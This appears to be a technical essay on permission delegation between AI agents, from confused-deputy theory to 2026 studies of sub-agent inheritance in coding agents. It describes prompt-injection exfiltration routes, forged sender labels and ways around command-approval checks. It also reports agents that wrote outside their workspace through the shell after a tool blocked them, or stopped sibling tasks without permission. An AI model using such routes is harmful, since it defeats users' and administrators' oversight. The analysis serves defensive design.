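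However, the caller now has to trust the program. In Oracle's example, a junior programmer writes a procedure to check syntax, and a manager runs it. While it runs, the procedure has all of the manager's privileges, so the programmer could rewrite it to give himself a raise or delete a bad performance appraisal.

To stop a procedure's owner from misusing the privileges of whoever runs it, Oracle checks whether the owner has permission to inherit those privileges. By default, every user has this permission over every new account, so the check gives little protection until someone revokes the default. Granting the permission to an owner also covers any procedure they write later. The same problem would arise if an orchestrator with broad permissions asked an outside company's agent to summarise one file. If the agent ran with its caller's permissions, it could read everything the orchestrator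 can. Hostile text in the file might exploit that access even if the agent's developer is honest.

The caller's permissions can also stop a specialist from doing its job. When Planner calls Records, Records has only Planner's calendar permission and cannot read the customer records. To make the lookup work, the company would have to let Planner read them too. With the user's permissions, the lookup works because Ana is allowed to read the records. The best argument for letting agents act as the user is that one agent can then serve a thousand employees with different rights, without anyone maintaining a separate list of permissions for it.

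The main objection is that people usually have far more permissions than a single task needs. In the invoice example, someone who handles invoices may well be allowed to pay them, and then the payment would pass the check. The rule limits the agents to what the user could do, which may be much more than the user asked for. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to a person's account with another service. A typical permission, such as "files.read", does not specify the task for which the program may read the files.

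If a service receives only the user's identity, its log will attribute everything the agents did to that user. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires the record to distinguish the user from the agent. Some token formats do this by naming both. Without such a record, Ana might have to answer for a deletion she neither requested nor knew about.

### Overlapping permissions

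The agent–user overlap keeps much of this convenience and removes an important danger. If an outside summarising agent has permission to read only shared documents, it cannot use Ana's access to customer records, regardless of who wrote its code or what text it reads. Ana's legitimate lookup still works, and Mail refuses to send the customer data outside the company. The company must maintain a list of permissions for each agent, but it needs one anyway to limit what a faulty agent can do.

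But allowing only the overlap would break the Moo leader board, because players don't have permission to write to the file. An agent that told employees the average salary in their department without showing them individual salaries would fail for the same reason. A company that wants such services has to make exceptions for them. The rule also fails to stop the payment in the invoice example if both the user and the finance agent are allowed to make payments.

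Chain overlap would stop it if the orchestrator has no permission to pay. This rule has been tried on a large scale in Java, whose programs often mix code from several suppliers. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes the method, known as stack inspection. Java groups code into protection domains, each with its own permissions. When a piece of code tries to open a file, for example, the system checks the chain of calls that led to the attempt and requires every domain in it to have permission. A program therefore cannot gain permissions by calling a more powerful program or being called by one.

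Applied strictly, this rule breaks ordinary functions. An application may have no right to read font files, but Java's own display code has to read them to show a document. Java therefore added a method called doPrivileged, which lets code use its own permissions regardless of what its callers hold. Any code it then calls must still have the required permission.

The exception makes the confused deputy problem possible again. Suppose a logging component uses doPrivileged to open its log file, but takes the file's name from a setting that anyone can change. A caller with no file permissions can change the name, and the component will overwrite a different file, as Hardy's compiler did.

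Java's developers eventually gave up on the mechanism. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains that an application needed every permission that the libraries it called needed, even those it had no use for itself. Library developers could prevent this with doPrivileged, but few wanted to learn how to use it safely. The easiest course was to grant every permission to everything. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods in Java's standard libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own. Even getting the current local time required raised permissions, because the time code had to read a file of time zones. Version 24 of Java's development kit permanently disabled the system.

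Only some of this applies to agents. Speed is less of a concern, because a permission check takes almost no time compared with a call to a language model, whereas Java's checks were slow compared with the operations they protected. Java also lost much of its need for the mechanism when web browsers stopped running downloaded Java programs. The spread of permissions is a more serious warning. To make Ana's lookup work under chain overlap, the company would have to let Planner read customer records, so a rule meant to limit Planner would end up broadening its permissions. In a larger company, orchestrators would need all the permissions of every specialist they might call, and would become the most valuable agents for an attacker to control.

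### The composite principal

A system can apply chain overlap only if it knows the whole chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* observes that existing systems often keep only one part of it. Some OAuth arrangements carry the original user's identity forward. In a service mesh, a layer of software that manages traffic between an organisation's programs, each service typically verifies only its immediate caller. The architecture's composite principal preserves the whole chain. For participants 0 to n, with capability sets K₀ to Kₙ recorded at delegation, the acting agent may use only

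K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after the system has removed any capabilities that have expired.

The architecture also requires each participant to delegate no more than it holds, which matters most over several hops. Planner cannot give Records the right to read customer records unless Planner has that right itself. Java has the same problem. The paper's claim that its model rules out the confused deputy is also too strong. The acting agent can never exceed the user's authority, so an outsider could not use it to overwrite a billing file. But if everyone on the chain holds two permissions and the user meant only one to be used, the intersection still contains both. If Ana asks about one customer and hostile text leads the agents to look up another, the check still allows it.

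K* can be out of date because it uses the capabilities held at the time of delegation. If the company withdraws Ana's access to the customer records, her earlier delegations still grant that access until they expire. The paper limits this problem by giving every capability an expiry time. Besanson instead computes the intersection when the agent acts, so withdrawing a permission anywhere on the chain takes effect at the next check. This is safer, but the system must be able to look up everyone's current permissions.

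Neither method accounts for people and agents who influenced a request without being on the calling chain. When Planner calls Mail, Records has already finished and left the chain, and the person who wrote the text in the customer record was never on it. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the graph of who delegated authority from the graph of where information came from, and recommend checking both before an agent uses a tool. The composite principal covers only the delegation graph, although the Five-Plane architecture adds rules based on what an agent has read earlier in a session.

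### Passing a token with the request

Under the token rule, the requester chooses exactly what the invoked agent may use. If Records receives a token for one customer's record, it can read only that record, even though Ana may read them all. In the invoice example, the finance agent could not pay if the user supplied only tokens for reading the inbox. This rule comes closest to limiting agents to what the user asked for. The receiving agent also does not need to look up anyone's permissions.

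That last property is useful when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that governs all the agents can compare Ana's permissions with those of Records. An outside agent usually cannot see Ana's entry in her company's directory, and her company has no reliable list of what the outside agent may do. The service holding the resource can check a token without either list, as long as it recognises the issuer.

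The main difficulty is deciding in advance which tokens a task requires. Planner may have to read Ana's calendar before it knows which customer she is meeting. Ana could give it a token for all the records, which loses most of the benefit, or approve each new request, which loses much of the convenience. A service could issue tokens as needed, but it would have to decide whether each request fits what Ana wanted.

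An agent that holds several tokens must also use the right one. Hardy's compiler had fixed code for each kind of output, so a programmer could make sure that statistics always went to STAT. A language model that holds tokens for two customers' records could mix up the tokens, or follow instructions in hostile text to use the wrong one.

Hardy's solution is also less strict than the token rule in the table. His compiler keeps its own token for STAT, because users should not be able to write there directly. If Mail also kept its own token for sending outside mail, Planner could get customer data out of the company, just as it can when each agent uses its own permissions. Mail would not be a confused deputy in this case, because its purpose is to send messages for others.

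### Requests that serve several people

The rules so far assume that each request comes from one person, but a purchase may involve an employee, a manager and the finance department. Besanson offers two ways to combine their authority. With "all-of" composition, every relevant person must authorise the action. With "any-of" composition, one qualified person is enough, as when any senior doctor may approve an emergency exception. The designer chooses one for each kind of action. All-of is the default, because a system that silently accepted any one person's authority could act without an approval it needed.

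Besanson writes all-of as an intersection and any-of as a union. The intersection works only if each person's set lists the actions that person agrees to. If the employee's set contains "request purchase", the manager's "approve purchase" and the finance department's "release funds", the three sets have nothing in common and no purchase can go ahead. If all three contain "buy this laptop for this price", the intersection gives the intended result.

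A more serious problem with the union is that it can create conjunctive outcomes. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben use Planner for a joint project, and Ben may send outside mail but may not read customer records. Under any-of, Ana's authority covers reading the records and Ben's covers sending the message, so Planner can send the data out even though neither of them could have done so alone. A designer who allows any-of for single actions therefore needs a separate check on what those actions can do together.

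SARC then intersects the people's combined authority with the authority of everyone on the calling chain and of the agent about to act, and it stops the workflow if nothing remains. In Ana and Ben's case this would prevent the leak, because Planner has neither of the permissions involved, but it would also prevent the legitimate lookup. A mail server that checks only Mail's own login will accept the message whatever the intersection contains, so Besanson requires tools to respect the authority supplied with each call.

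The published algorithm also seems to undermine any-of. It includes the person who started the request in the calling chain, so that person's limits still apply after the union. If a nurse starts a request and a senior doctor authorises an exception, the nurse's lack of authority would still block it. The accompanying text implies instead that the union sets the authority at the start of the chain and only the agents narrow it after that, which is the order emergency exceptions need.

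### Matching the rule to the call

An agent is suited to acting under its own permissions when it performs one narrow operation, such as reporting an average salary, on data its callers should not see. The operation should accept only a few well-defined inputs, and ordinary code should enforce its limits. Mail doesn't meet these conditions because it sends any text to any address. The company could fix this by limiting it to sending fixed meeting invitations to approved recipients.

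The caller's permissions suit a helper that an agent creates to do part of its own work, such as reading half of a long calendar. The helper has no separate job that would require other permissions, and the caller remains responsible for the result. The caller's permissions also suit a general-purpose operation that a person invokes directly. Oracle recommends using the invoker's privileges for powerful procedures with adjustable inputs. When there is only one step between user and program, the user is the caller, so their permissions are the same. Over longer chains, using the user's permissions makes sense mainly when the company trusts every agent with everything the user can do.

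For most specialist agents that serve employees inside one company, the agent–user overlap is a better default. It allows Ana's lookup, blocks outside mail and limits what a compromised specialist can do with her access. Chain overlap suits payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, where a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken action. Tokens are the best choice when a task involves resources that someone can name in advance, or when a request crosses into another organisation. If several people have a stake in the action, the designer also has to decide whose agreement it requires.

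A company can use different rules for different calls, as databases do for different procedures, but one exception can bring back the original problem. If Planner and Records each use only the permissions that the user also has, but Mail still uses all of its own, customer data can leave the company by the same route as before.

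## What do current agent systems do when one agent starts another?

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which change files and run commands on a developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode can all create child agents and give them part of a task. Most of these products use a form of the caller's permissions rule, one of the six rules, in which a child runs under the limits in force for its parent.

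Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when one agent starts another. Starting a child agent rarely lets a coding agent reach anything new, because the parent could usually do the same things itself, but it does increase the number of agents that can do them. In some systems, the child also receives the parent's instructions and logins.

### Documented defaults

Codex can confine an agent's commands with a sandbox that the operating system enforces. In Codex's more cautious modes, an agent needs approval to write outside the workspace, the folder that holds its project. According to OpenAI's documentation, sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy. If a sub-agent needs approval for an action, the request goes to the user with a label showing which agent it came from. If nobody is there to answer, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error.

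When Codex starts a child agent, it also reapplies any changes the user has made to the sandbox or approvals during the session. An older version of OpenAI's page includes the "--yolo" switch, which turns off both protections. A user who loosens the limits for one command therefore loosens them for every child the agent starts afterwards.

Other settings limit how many child agents there can be. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the defaults as one level of nesting and six agents working at once. A developer can also set an individual agent to read-only, but changes to the parent's mode pass to its children, so it would be wise to test that setting after such a change.

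Before version 0.142, Codex created child agents only when the user asked it to delegate. That version added a proactive mode, in which Codex can also create them when it judges that delegation would help (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*). The parent's sandbox policy and the limits on the number and nesting of child agents still apply.

Claude Code separates an agent's tools from the rules for approving their use. According to Anthropic, its built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, but most have fewer tools. Anthropic warns developers who build their own agents with its software kit that all sub-agents inherit the parent's mode if that mode skips permission checks, accepts file edits automatically or lets a model decide on approvals. Kelly points out in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default* that a sub-agent also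 gets every tool available to sub-agents unless the developer lists the ones it should have. Anthropic says administrators can block one type of sub-agent or forbid delegation altogether.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these descriptions of inheritance before their products underwent the tests described below. The test results match the descriptions, but later releases may behave differently.

### Does a child escape its parent's limits?

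*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested what current agent systems do when one agent starts another. The title refers to a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. The paper argues that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work without its internal protections.

The tests covered Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in three modes: the default, one that accepts file edits, and one that bypasses permission checks. In each of the nine combinations, a script replaced the language model and tried to write a file outside the workspace through a child agent. The script always makes the attempt, so a failure means that the software blocked it, whereas a real model might have chosen not to try. Each combination ran five times, and in all 45 runs the child could write the file if and only if its parent could.

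In these tests, delegation neither removed a limit nor added one. The 45 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because scripted runs are deterministic and repeating one adds little. The experiment effectively contains nine observations of a single operation. It used one version of each product and ran without a user who could approve anything. Li and colleagues caution that five matching results out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

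A child can also influence its parent through the report it sends back. Each product attaches a label identifying the report's author to the parent's model. When a test child put a false label inside its report, Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label could not pass as genuine. In Codex CLI, the false label was indistinguishable from a real one. The tests did not cover whether a parent would act on it.

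Some systems limit how deeply sub-agents can nest. Vaughan reports a default limit of one level for Codex, and Kelly reports three for Anthropic's software kit, so the paper's claim that nothing limits nesting depth is too strong. Such limits reduce the number of agents without reducing what each can do.

### How many participants does an outcome need?

*AuthorityLens* covers a wider range of outcomes than writing one file. Its 599 outcomes include reading credentials, deleting files, deploying software and changing business records. It examines three configurations of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI, and determines which groups of principals can bring about each outcome. A principal can be a person, an agent that acts or a model that reviews requests.

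A group is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring it about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. For example, deleting a file outside the workspace in Codex's Ask mode requires the user's approval, so the minimal coalition is {assistant, user}, where the assistant is the main coding agent. In Full Access mode, the assistant can delete the file alone, so the minimal coalition is {assistant}. The group {assistant, user} is still sufficient in this mode, but it is no longer minimal.

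A configuration can pass through many states as agents start and stop, so the study collects the minimal coalitions from every state that the configuration allows. Three measures summarise them:

- System Authority, v, is the share of the 599 outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about.
- Authority Separation, m̄, is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that are possible.
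- Principal Authority, a(p), measures how much one principal p can bring about, with less credit when it needs others.

For the last measure, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. Then

a(p) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

where the sum runs over all 599 outcomes, and an outcome adds zero if p belongs to no minimal coalition for it. A principal therefore gets 1 for an outcome it can reach alone and ½ for one that needs a partner.

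In Ask mode, Codex's assistant can reach 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Its score is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 ≈ 0.764

The user gets (279/2)/599 ≈ 0.233. System Authority is 597/599 ≈ 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 ≈ 1.467.

The researchers obtained the counts by inspecting the source code of fixed versions from August 2026 and running the operations in controlled environments. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the results show what can happen if a reviewer agrees but don't measure how often reviewers agree. The table lists ten of the 13 configurations.

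| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
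| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

Full Access adds only two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, both through a session that is already open. It mainly removes the reviewer. The assistant could reach 53% of the 599 outcomes alone in Ask mode, and can reach all of them alone in Full Access.

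Li and colleagues found that Codex's sandbox stopped writes outside the workspace in the default mode, but their runs had no user to approve the write. *AuthorityLens* counts what the assistant and the user can do together, so the two findings are compatible. For Gemini CLI, the two studies cover different situations, because *AuthorityLens* excludes runs without a user.

Codex's Auto mode has the same counts as Ask, but a model called Guardian reviews the requests in place of the user. The measures count every reviewer as one more participant, regardless of how careful or independent it is. They cannot show whether Guardian would refuse the requests a person would refuse, or whether a person who is tired would still refuse requests.

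Guardian also has tools. Its settings describe it as read-only, but it can bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 only read information, and the other 30 include changing open terminals and cancelling an unfinished database transaction. Giving a child agent read-only access to files does not stop it from changing other things. A company that adds a reviewer to restrain one agent may therefore also be adding another agent that can act.

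### Copies and checks

Adding an agent can copy authority or divide it. Suppose Ana's company starts a second Planner with the same permissions as the first. Either Planner can now get Mail to send a message, which *AuthorityLens* calls authority replication. If the company instead requires Reviewer to approve every message, Planner can no longer get one sent on its own, which *AuthorityLens* calls authority separation.

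Each child in Codex is a copy of the main assistant and always has the same score, which is 1.000 with Full Access and 0.764 in the other two modes. Scores are not divided among agents, so with ten children in either of those two modes, every agent would still score 0.764, and both measures for the whole system would stay the same.

In Ask and Auto, child agents' requests go to the same reviewer as the main assistant's, so a parent can't avoid review by handing an action to a child. The child can't approve the action either. This is better than the arrangement where Planner could get both a draft and an approval by calling different agents.

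Gemini CLI's child agents vary in how much they can do. Generalist matches the main assistant's score in every mode where agents can run commands. Investigator can only read and search, so it reaches 69 of the 599 outcomes, a score of about 0.115, when no model reviews its requests. CLI Help looks up documentation and reaches none of the outcomes. A child can therefore be much less powerful than its parent, but only if its tools are narrower.

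Model review in Gemini CLI is an example of separation. In Yolo mode, which seldom prompts the user, adding model review lowers the main assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 because nearly every outcome then also needs the reviewer. The number of possible outcomes stays at 552.

These scores depend on which agents count as taking part in an action. *AuthorityLens* treats starting a child agent as preparation, so it leaves the parent out of the coalition when the child later acts. This is reasonable for testing whether one agent checks another, because a parent that requests an action provides no check on it. But it makes the child look more independent than it is, since the parent decides whether the child exists and usually what it works on.

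Replication makes no new outcomes possible, but it gives attackers more agents to target. Each child reads its own files and web pages, and hostile text in any of them could mislead it. If the child has all of its parent's authority, an attacker who misleads it gains as much as by misleading the parent. An administrator who wants to stop the work also has more agents to find.

Ana's company is different because its agents are specialists. Planner gains access to customer records and outside mail by calling agents that hold permissions it lacks. A Codex assistant gains almost nothing from its child agents because it already has all their permissions, so its composite reachable authority is roughly its own authority. The danger there comes from giving one agent so much authority.

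### Fewer permissions, almost the same authority

OpenCode gives each type of child agent its own set of permissions rather than simply passing on the parent's, then removes some powers over the workflow. Children cannot update the main task list, and by default they cannot start further agents. The permission lists give children less authority than their parent, but every type of child that can act gets the same score as the main agent, 0.896, because each can reach the same 537 outcomes alone.

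Both descriptions are correct, because the lost permissions govern how agents organise their work, while the 599 outcomes concern files, accounts, services and other resources. The children keep the shell, which runs commands on the computer, and a command can do almost anything to those resources that another tool could.

The shell also explains why OpenCode's Plan and Build modes reach the same outcomes. In Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary file editor, but it can still change files with shell commands. It can also start a child agent from the Build settings, and that child can use the editor. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

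An OpenCode child can hold a permission that its parent lacks. In another example, a child called Explore can read a project's credentials file with the ordinary reading tool, while the main agent needs the user's approval to do the same. Delegation makes no difference here, because the main agent can read the file with a command anyway. If the reading tool were the only way to read the file, delegation would let the main agent get its contents without the user's approval.

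This is consistent with the 45 runs in which children matched their parents, because Li and colleagues did not test OpenCode and measured one operation, not a list of permissions. Their results for the main agents support the same lesson about tools. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI in bypass mode, it used the shell to write a file outside the workspace in all five runs. In four of them, the file tool had already blocked the write.

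Checks on commands have a similar weakness. Codex and OpenCode both ask for approval when they recognise certain dangerous commands, but *AuthorityLens* found ways to get the same effect in forms they did not recognise. In Codex's Ask and Auto modes, the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace. OpenCode had no sandbox to block them, so an agent could make those deletions without the user's approval. The researchers reported the problem to both developers in September 2026, and later releases may have fixed it.

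The researchers may have overlooked some routes, so the table's counts of possible outcomes are lower bounds and its numbers of required participants are upper bounds. An overlooked route could move an individual agent's score either way. The study also gives every outcome equal weight, so clearing a terminal screen counts as much as deploying software, and a configuration with a slightly higher score is not necessarily more dangerous.

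### Inherited instructions and logins

These measures record what an agent can do, not what it is likely to try, so they would not change if a child agent also received its parent's conversation. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) study the effects of inheriting a conversation in *When Child Inherits*. They start with an agent that an attacker has already compromised and ask whether the damage can spread.

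Their model is a family tree of agents. A main agent sits at the top, and every other agent has one parent, a role and a way of inheriting memory. A secure system should satisfy three conditions, which they call invariants:

- Termination scope: agent a may stop agent b only if a has the power to stop agents and is either b's parent or the main agent.
- Memory isolation: if b is a child of a, then b's memory m(b) must lie within m(a) under full inheritance, within a part that a selects under partial inheritance, and must be empty if b is meant to inherit nothing.
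- Resource access: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is b's role and τ gives the tools and services that the role is allowed to use.

The resource condition does not compare the child with its parent. An agent with few permissions could create a child with a powerful role, and the child would satisfy the condition as long as it stayed within that role. OpenCode's Plan agent does much the same when it creates a child that can edit files. Cai and colleagues propose a defence that addresses this gap by forbidding a parent to grant anything it does not hold.

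The model was tested mainly on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, with mostly default settings and command-line access switched on. A child agent could receive its parent's chat history and tool settings, and could fall back on the parent's logins. In one test, a standing instruction to the main agent also took effect in a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history.

Children also got every tool except four that manage sessions, whatever their role. As in OpenCode, they lost some control over the workflow but kept the shell. In another test, a user asked one child to stop a sibling that was tracking the price of Bitcoin, and the child did so without permission from their shared parent. The paper attributes this to the agent's reasoning, but the agent must have used a tool to stop the task, and ordinary code could check for permission when that tool is called.

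A child agent works from a snapshot of its parent's memory, so a later correction may never reach it. If a user finds and removes a malicious instruction from the main agent's conversation, a child that is already running may continue to follow it. Limiting what children inherit would reduce this risk, but would not help with an instruction that had already been passed on.

The same problems appeared with five other language models from five different companies, so they are unlikely to come from the quirks of one model. The paper reports neither the number of runs nor success rates, so the tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often.

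Whether something counts as a violation also depends on what the designer intended. Copying the whole conversation breaks the memory condition only if the child agent was supposed to receive less. Likewise, a child can exceed its role's tools only if someone has listed them, and OpenClaw did not enforce any such list. The results show how far OpenClaw was from the policy the researchers recommend, which is not quite the same as showing that it broke its own rules.

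Two other open-source systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, copied less. They start each child from a prompt written for its role, and they have no long-lived children that a user can instruct to stop a sibling. Neither system ties tools strictly to roles or passes later corrections to children already working. Cai and colleagues conclude that these systems are safer mainly because they have fewer features.

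Claude's sub-agents also start with a fresh conversation unless the user or developer chooses a fork, which continues the existing one. According to Anthropic, only the child's final message returns to the parent. A child can inherit its parent's permission mode without inheriting its conversation. Starting fresh prevents hostile text in the parent's conversation from passing to the child automatically, but a misled parent can still include that text in the task it assigns.

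The right to stop an agent is of little use if the stop command fails. Li and colleagues tested stop commands on background tasks. Claude Code reported that a task had stopped when its process was still running, Codex CLI stopped the correct process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. The problem in Claude Code was that an agent entitled to stop a task could receive a false report of success, whereas in OpenClaw the wrong agent could stop a task.

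### Chains that cross organisations

The figures for coding agents should not be applied to a chain that crosses organisations, because a coding agent and its children usually run on one computer, under one user's account and inside one program. That program can copy the parent's sandbox, send every approval request to the same reviewer and give the child the same tools. If Ana's Planner asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel, her company's software cannot set that agent's permissions. The travel company's agent will use its own permissions or a token sent with the request.

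Such an agent is also more likely to add authority that the agent calling it lacks. A Codex child has mostly the same authority as its parent, while the travel agent might be able to charge a corporate account or see other customers' bookings. *AuthorityLens* would not capture this added authority, because it treats existing logins to outside services as part of the environment and does not count the agents or people behind those services as participants.

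Cai and colleagues' model would also need changes, because it gives every child one parent and lets a main agent at the top stop everything. An outside agent may serve hundreds of callers, and none of them would have the right to shut it down.

The methods transfer to an outside organisation's agents better than the numbers do. If the organisation disclosed what its agents can do, an analyst could still list the outcomes that matter and find the smallest groups able to cause each one. The tests also suggest asking, before relying on such an agent, whether it can run general commands, which instructions and logins it receives, and who can stop it. Forged sender labels deserve more attention here because the calling company may see nothing of the outside agent's work except a written reply.

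## Can reachable authority be computed at all?

*AuthorityLens* may have overlooked some routes in its counts. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can find every route in every system, so there is no general algorithm for checking such counts for omissions. Later researchers built simpler models in which a program can always compute an answer, but that answer sometimes includes a danger that the real system does not have.

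### The safety question

Harrison and colleagues start from the table of rights that access lists and capability systems both store. They call it the access matrix, M. Its rows stand for subjects, which can act, and its columns stand for objects. Subjects are also objects, because one agent can hold rights over another. The cell M[s, o] lists the rights that subject s holds over object o.

A set of commands determines how the matrix can change. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

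confer_read(owner, friend, file): if M[owner, file] contains "own", enter "read" into M[friend, file]

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could leak a given right, meaning enter it into a cell that did not already contain it. The answer is often trivially yes, because an owner or administrator can grant the right. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing from the matrix, before the test, anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on. In Ana's company, an analyst would leave out the administrators and keep the agents.

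Someone analysing agents will usually ask a narrower question, such as whether Planner can ever get the right to read customer records. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, show that no algorithm can answer this question for every system either. They also criticise the original definition of a leak, which compares a cell with its contents just before the new entry. Under that definition, if the company withdrew Planner's access to the calendar and later restored it, the restoration would count as a leak. Comparing the cell with its contents in the starting matrix avoids this.

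### Why no algorithm works for every system

The 1976 proof shows that an access matrix can act as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape divided into cells and a head positioned at one of them. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in that cell. Depending on the symbol and the machine's current state, it writes a new symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters a new state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state.

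Harrison and colleagues represent the machine in the matrix like this:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Cell number i on the tape | Subject sᵢ |
| Cell i + 1 comes after cell i | sᵢ holds "own" over sᵢ₊₁ |
| Cell i contains the symbol X | sᵢ holds the right X over itself |
| The machine is in state q with its head at cell j | sⱼ holds the right q over itself |
| Cell k is the last one used so far | sₖ holds "end" over itself |

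Suppose a machine in state q, reading the symbol X, should write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command applies when a subject s owns another subject s′, and s′ holds the rights q and X over itself. It deletes those two rights, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself. The command for moving right past the last cell also creates a new subject.

The commands therefore simulate the machine step by step, and the right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could decide every safety question could also decide whether any given Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible.

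The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. A program can also find any leak by trying longer and longer sequences of commands, but it may never stop if there is no leak.

Some restrictions on the commands make the question decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer it correctly. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues with those in *Decidability* (2014), a set of university course slides.

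| Restriction | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but it may take a very long time |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each checks only one right | Yes |
| No command destroys anything, and each checks only one right | Yes |

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the proof for one-operation commands, and several textbooks repeat that mistake. Their corrected proof shows that the result still holds. The result has little practical use, because a one-operation command cannot both create an agent and give anyone a right over it. The restriction to one check excludes commands that require two rights together, so it is poorly suited to systems with conjunctive outcomes.

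Forbidding creation looks more promising, since every real computer limits how many agents it can run (Codex allows six at once by default). Harrison and colleagues warn that such a limit makes the question decidable but not easy. Without creation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

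### The take-grant model

An analyst can get a quick answer by giving up the freedom to define any command. The take-grant model represents a system as a graph, with arrows labelled by rights. Its subjects can act, while its objects, such as files, are passive. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, use four rights (read, write, take and grant) and four rules for changing the graph:

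- Take: a subject with the take right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right that the subject itself holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and choose its own rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it holds.

Suppose Ana's company lets Records take from Planner any token it needs for a lookup. At the start, the graph has three arrows: Planner can read the calendar, Records can read customer records, and Records has the take right over Planner. Rights seem able to move only from Planner to Records. But if both agents cooperate, Planner can get access to the customer records in four steps:

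| Step | New arrow |
|---|---|
| Planner creates an object called Folder | Planner → Folder: take, grant |
| Records takes a right from Planner | Records → Folder: grant |
| Records grants a right to Folder | Folder → customer records: read |
| Planner takes that right from Folder | Planner → customer records: read |

Without the first step, Planner could never get the right. An analyst who ignored agents' power to create things would therefore wrongly conclude that Planner could not reach the customer records.

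Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* shows that rights can also travel backwards along a grant arrow. In a group of subjects linked by take or grant arrows, called an island, any right that one subject holds can therefore spread to all the others, whichever way the arrows point. Rights can also pass between islands through passive objects, but only along certain patterns of arrows, called bridges.

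To find out whether Planner can get a right, an algorithm looks for something that already holds the right, a subject that can take it from there, and a chain of islands and bridges from that subject to one that can deliver the right to Planner. An ordinary graph search can check this in time linear in the size of the graph. The algorithm does not have to simulate the endless possible sequences of object creation, because the conditions for islands and bridges already account for everything that new objects could make possible.

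### Passing on the contents without the right

A test for the spread of rights would miss the leak in Ana's original company, because no agent there gives another a permission. Bishop and Snyder address such leaks by distinguishing two ways of getting information. In a *de jure* transfer, a user gets the right to read a file and uses it. In a *de facto* transfer, the user gets the contents, usually with someone's help, and may never hold the right.

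In the paper's example, Baker and Charlie share a mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into it, and Baker reads the copy. Reading the copy is not quite as good as having the right to read the original, because Charlie might copy it inaccurately and later changes will not appear. A third user, Abel, has the take right over Baker. Abel can use it to take the right to read the mailbox, then read what Charlie may have meant only for Baker. Abel's route combines a transfer of rights with a transfer of contents, so neither test alone would reveal it.

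Bishop and Snyder add four rules for the movement of information. Each infers a new possible flow from two existing links:

- Post: one subject writes to a place that another subject reads.
- Pass: a subject reads from a source and writes to a destination.
- Spy: one subject reads from another, which reads from a source.
- Find: one subject writes to another, which writes to a destination.

Applying the pass rule three times reveals the leak in Ana's company. Records reads a customer's details and writes them to Planner, Planner writes them to Mail, and Mail writes them to an outside inbox. The test for these flows also takes linear time, as does a test that allows both kinds of transfer.

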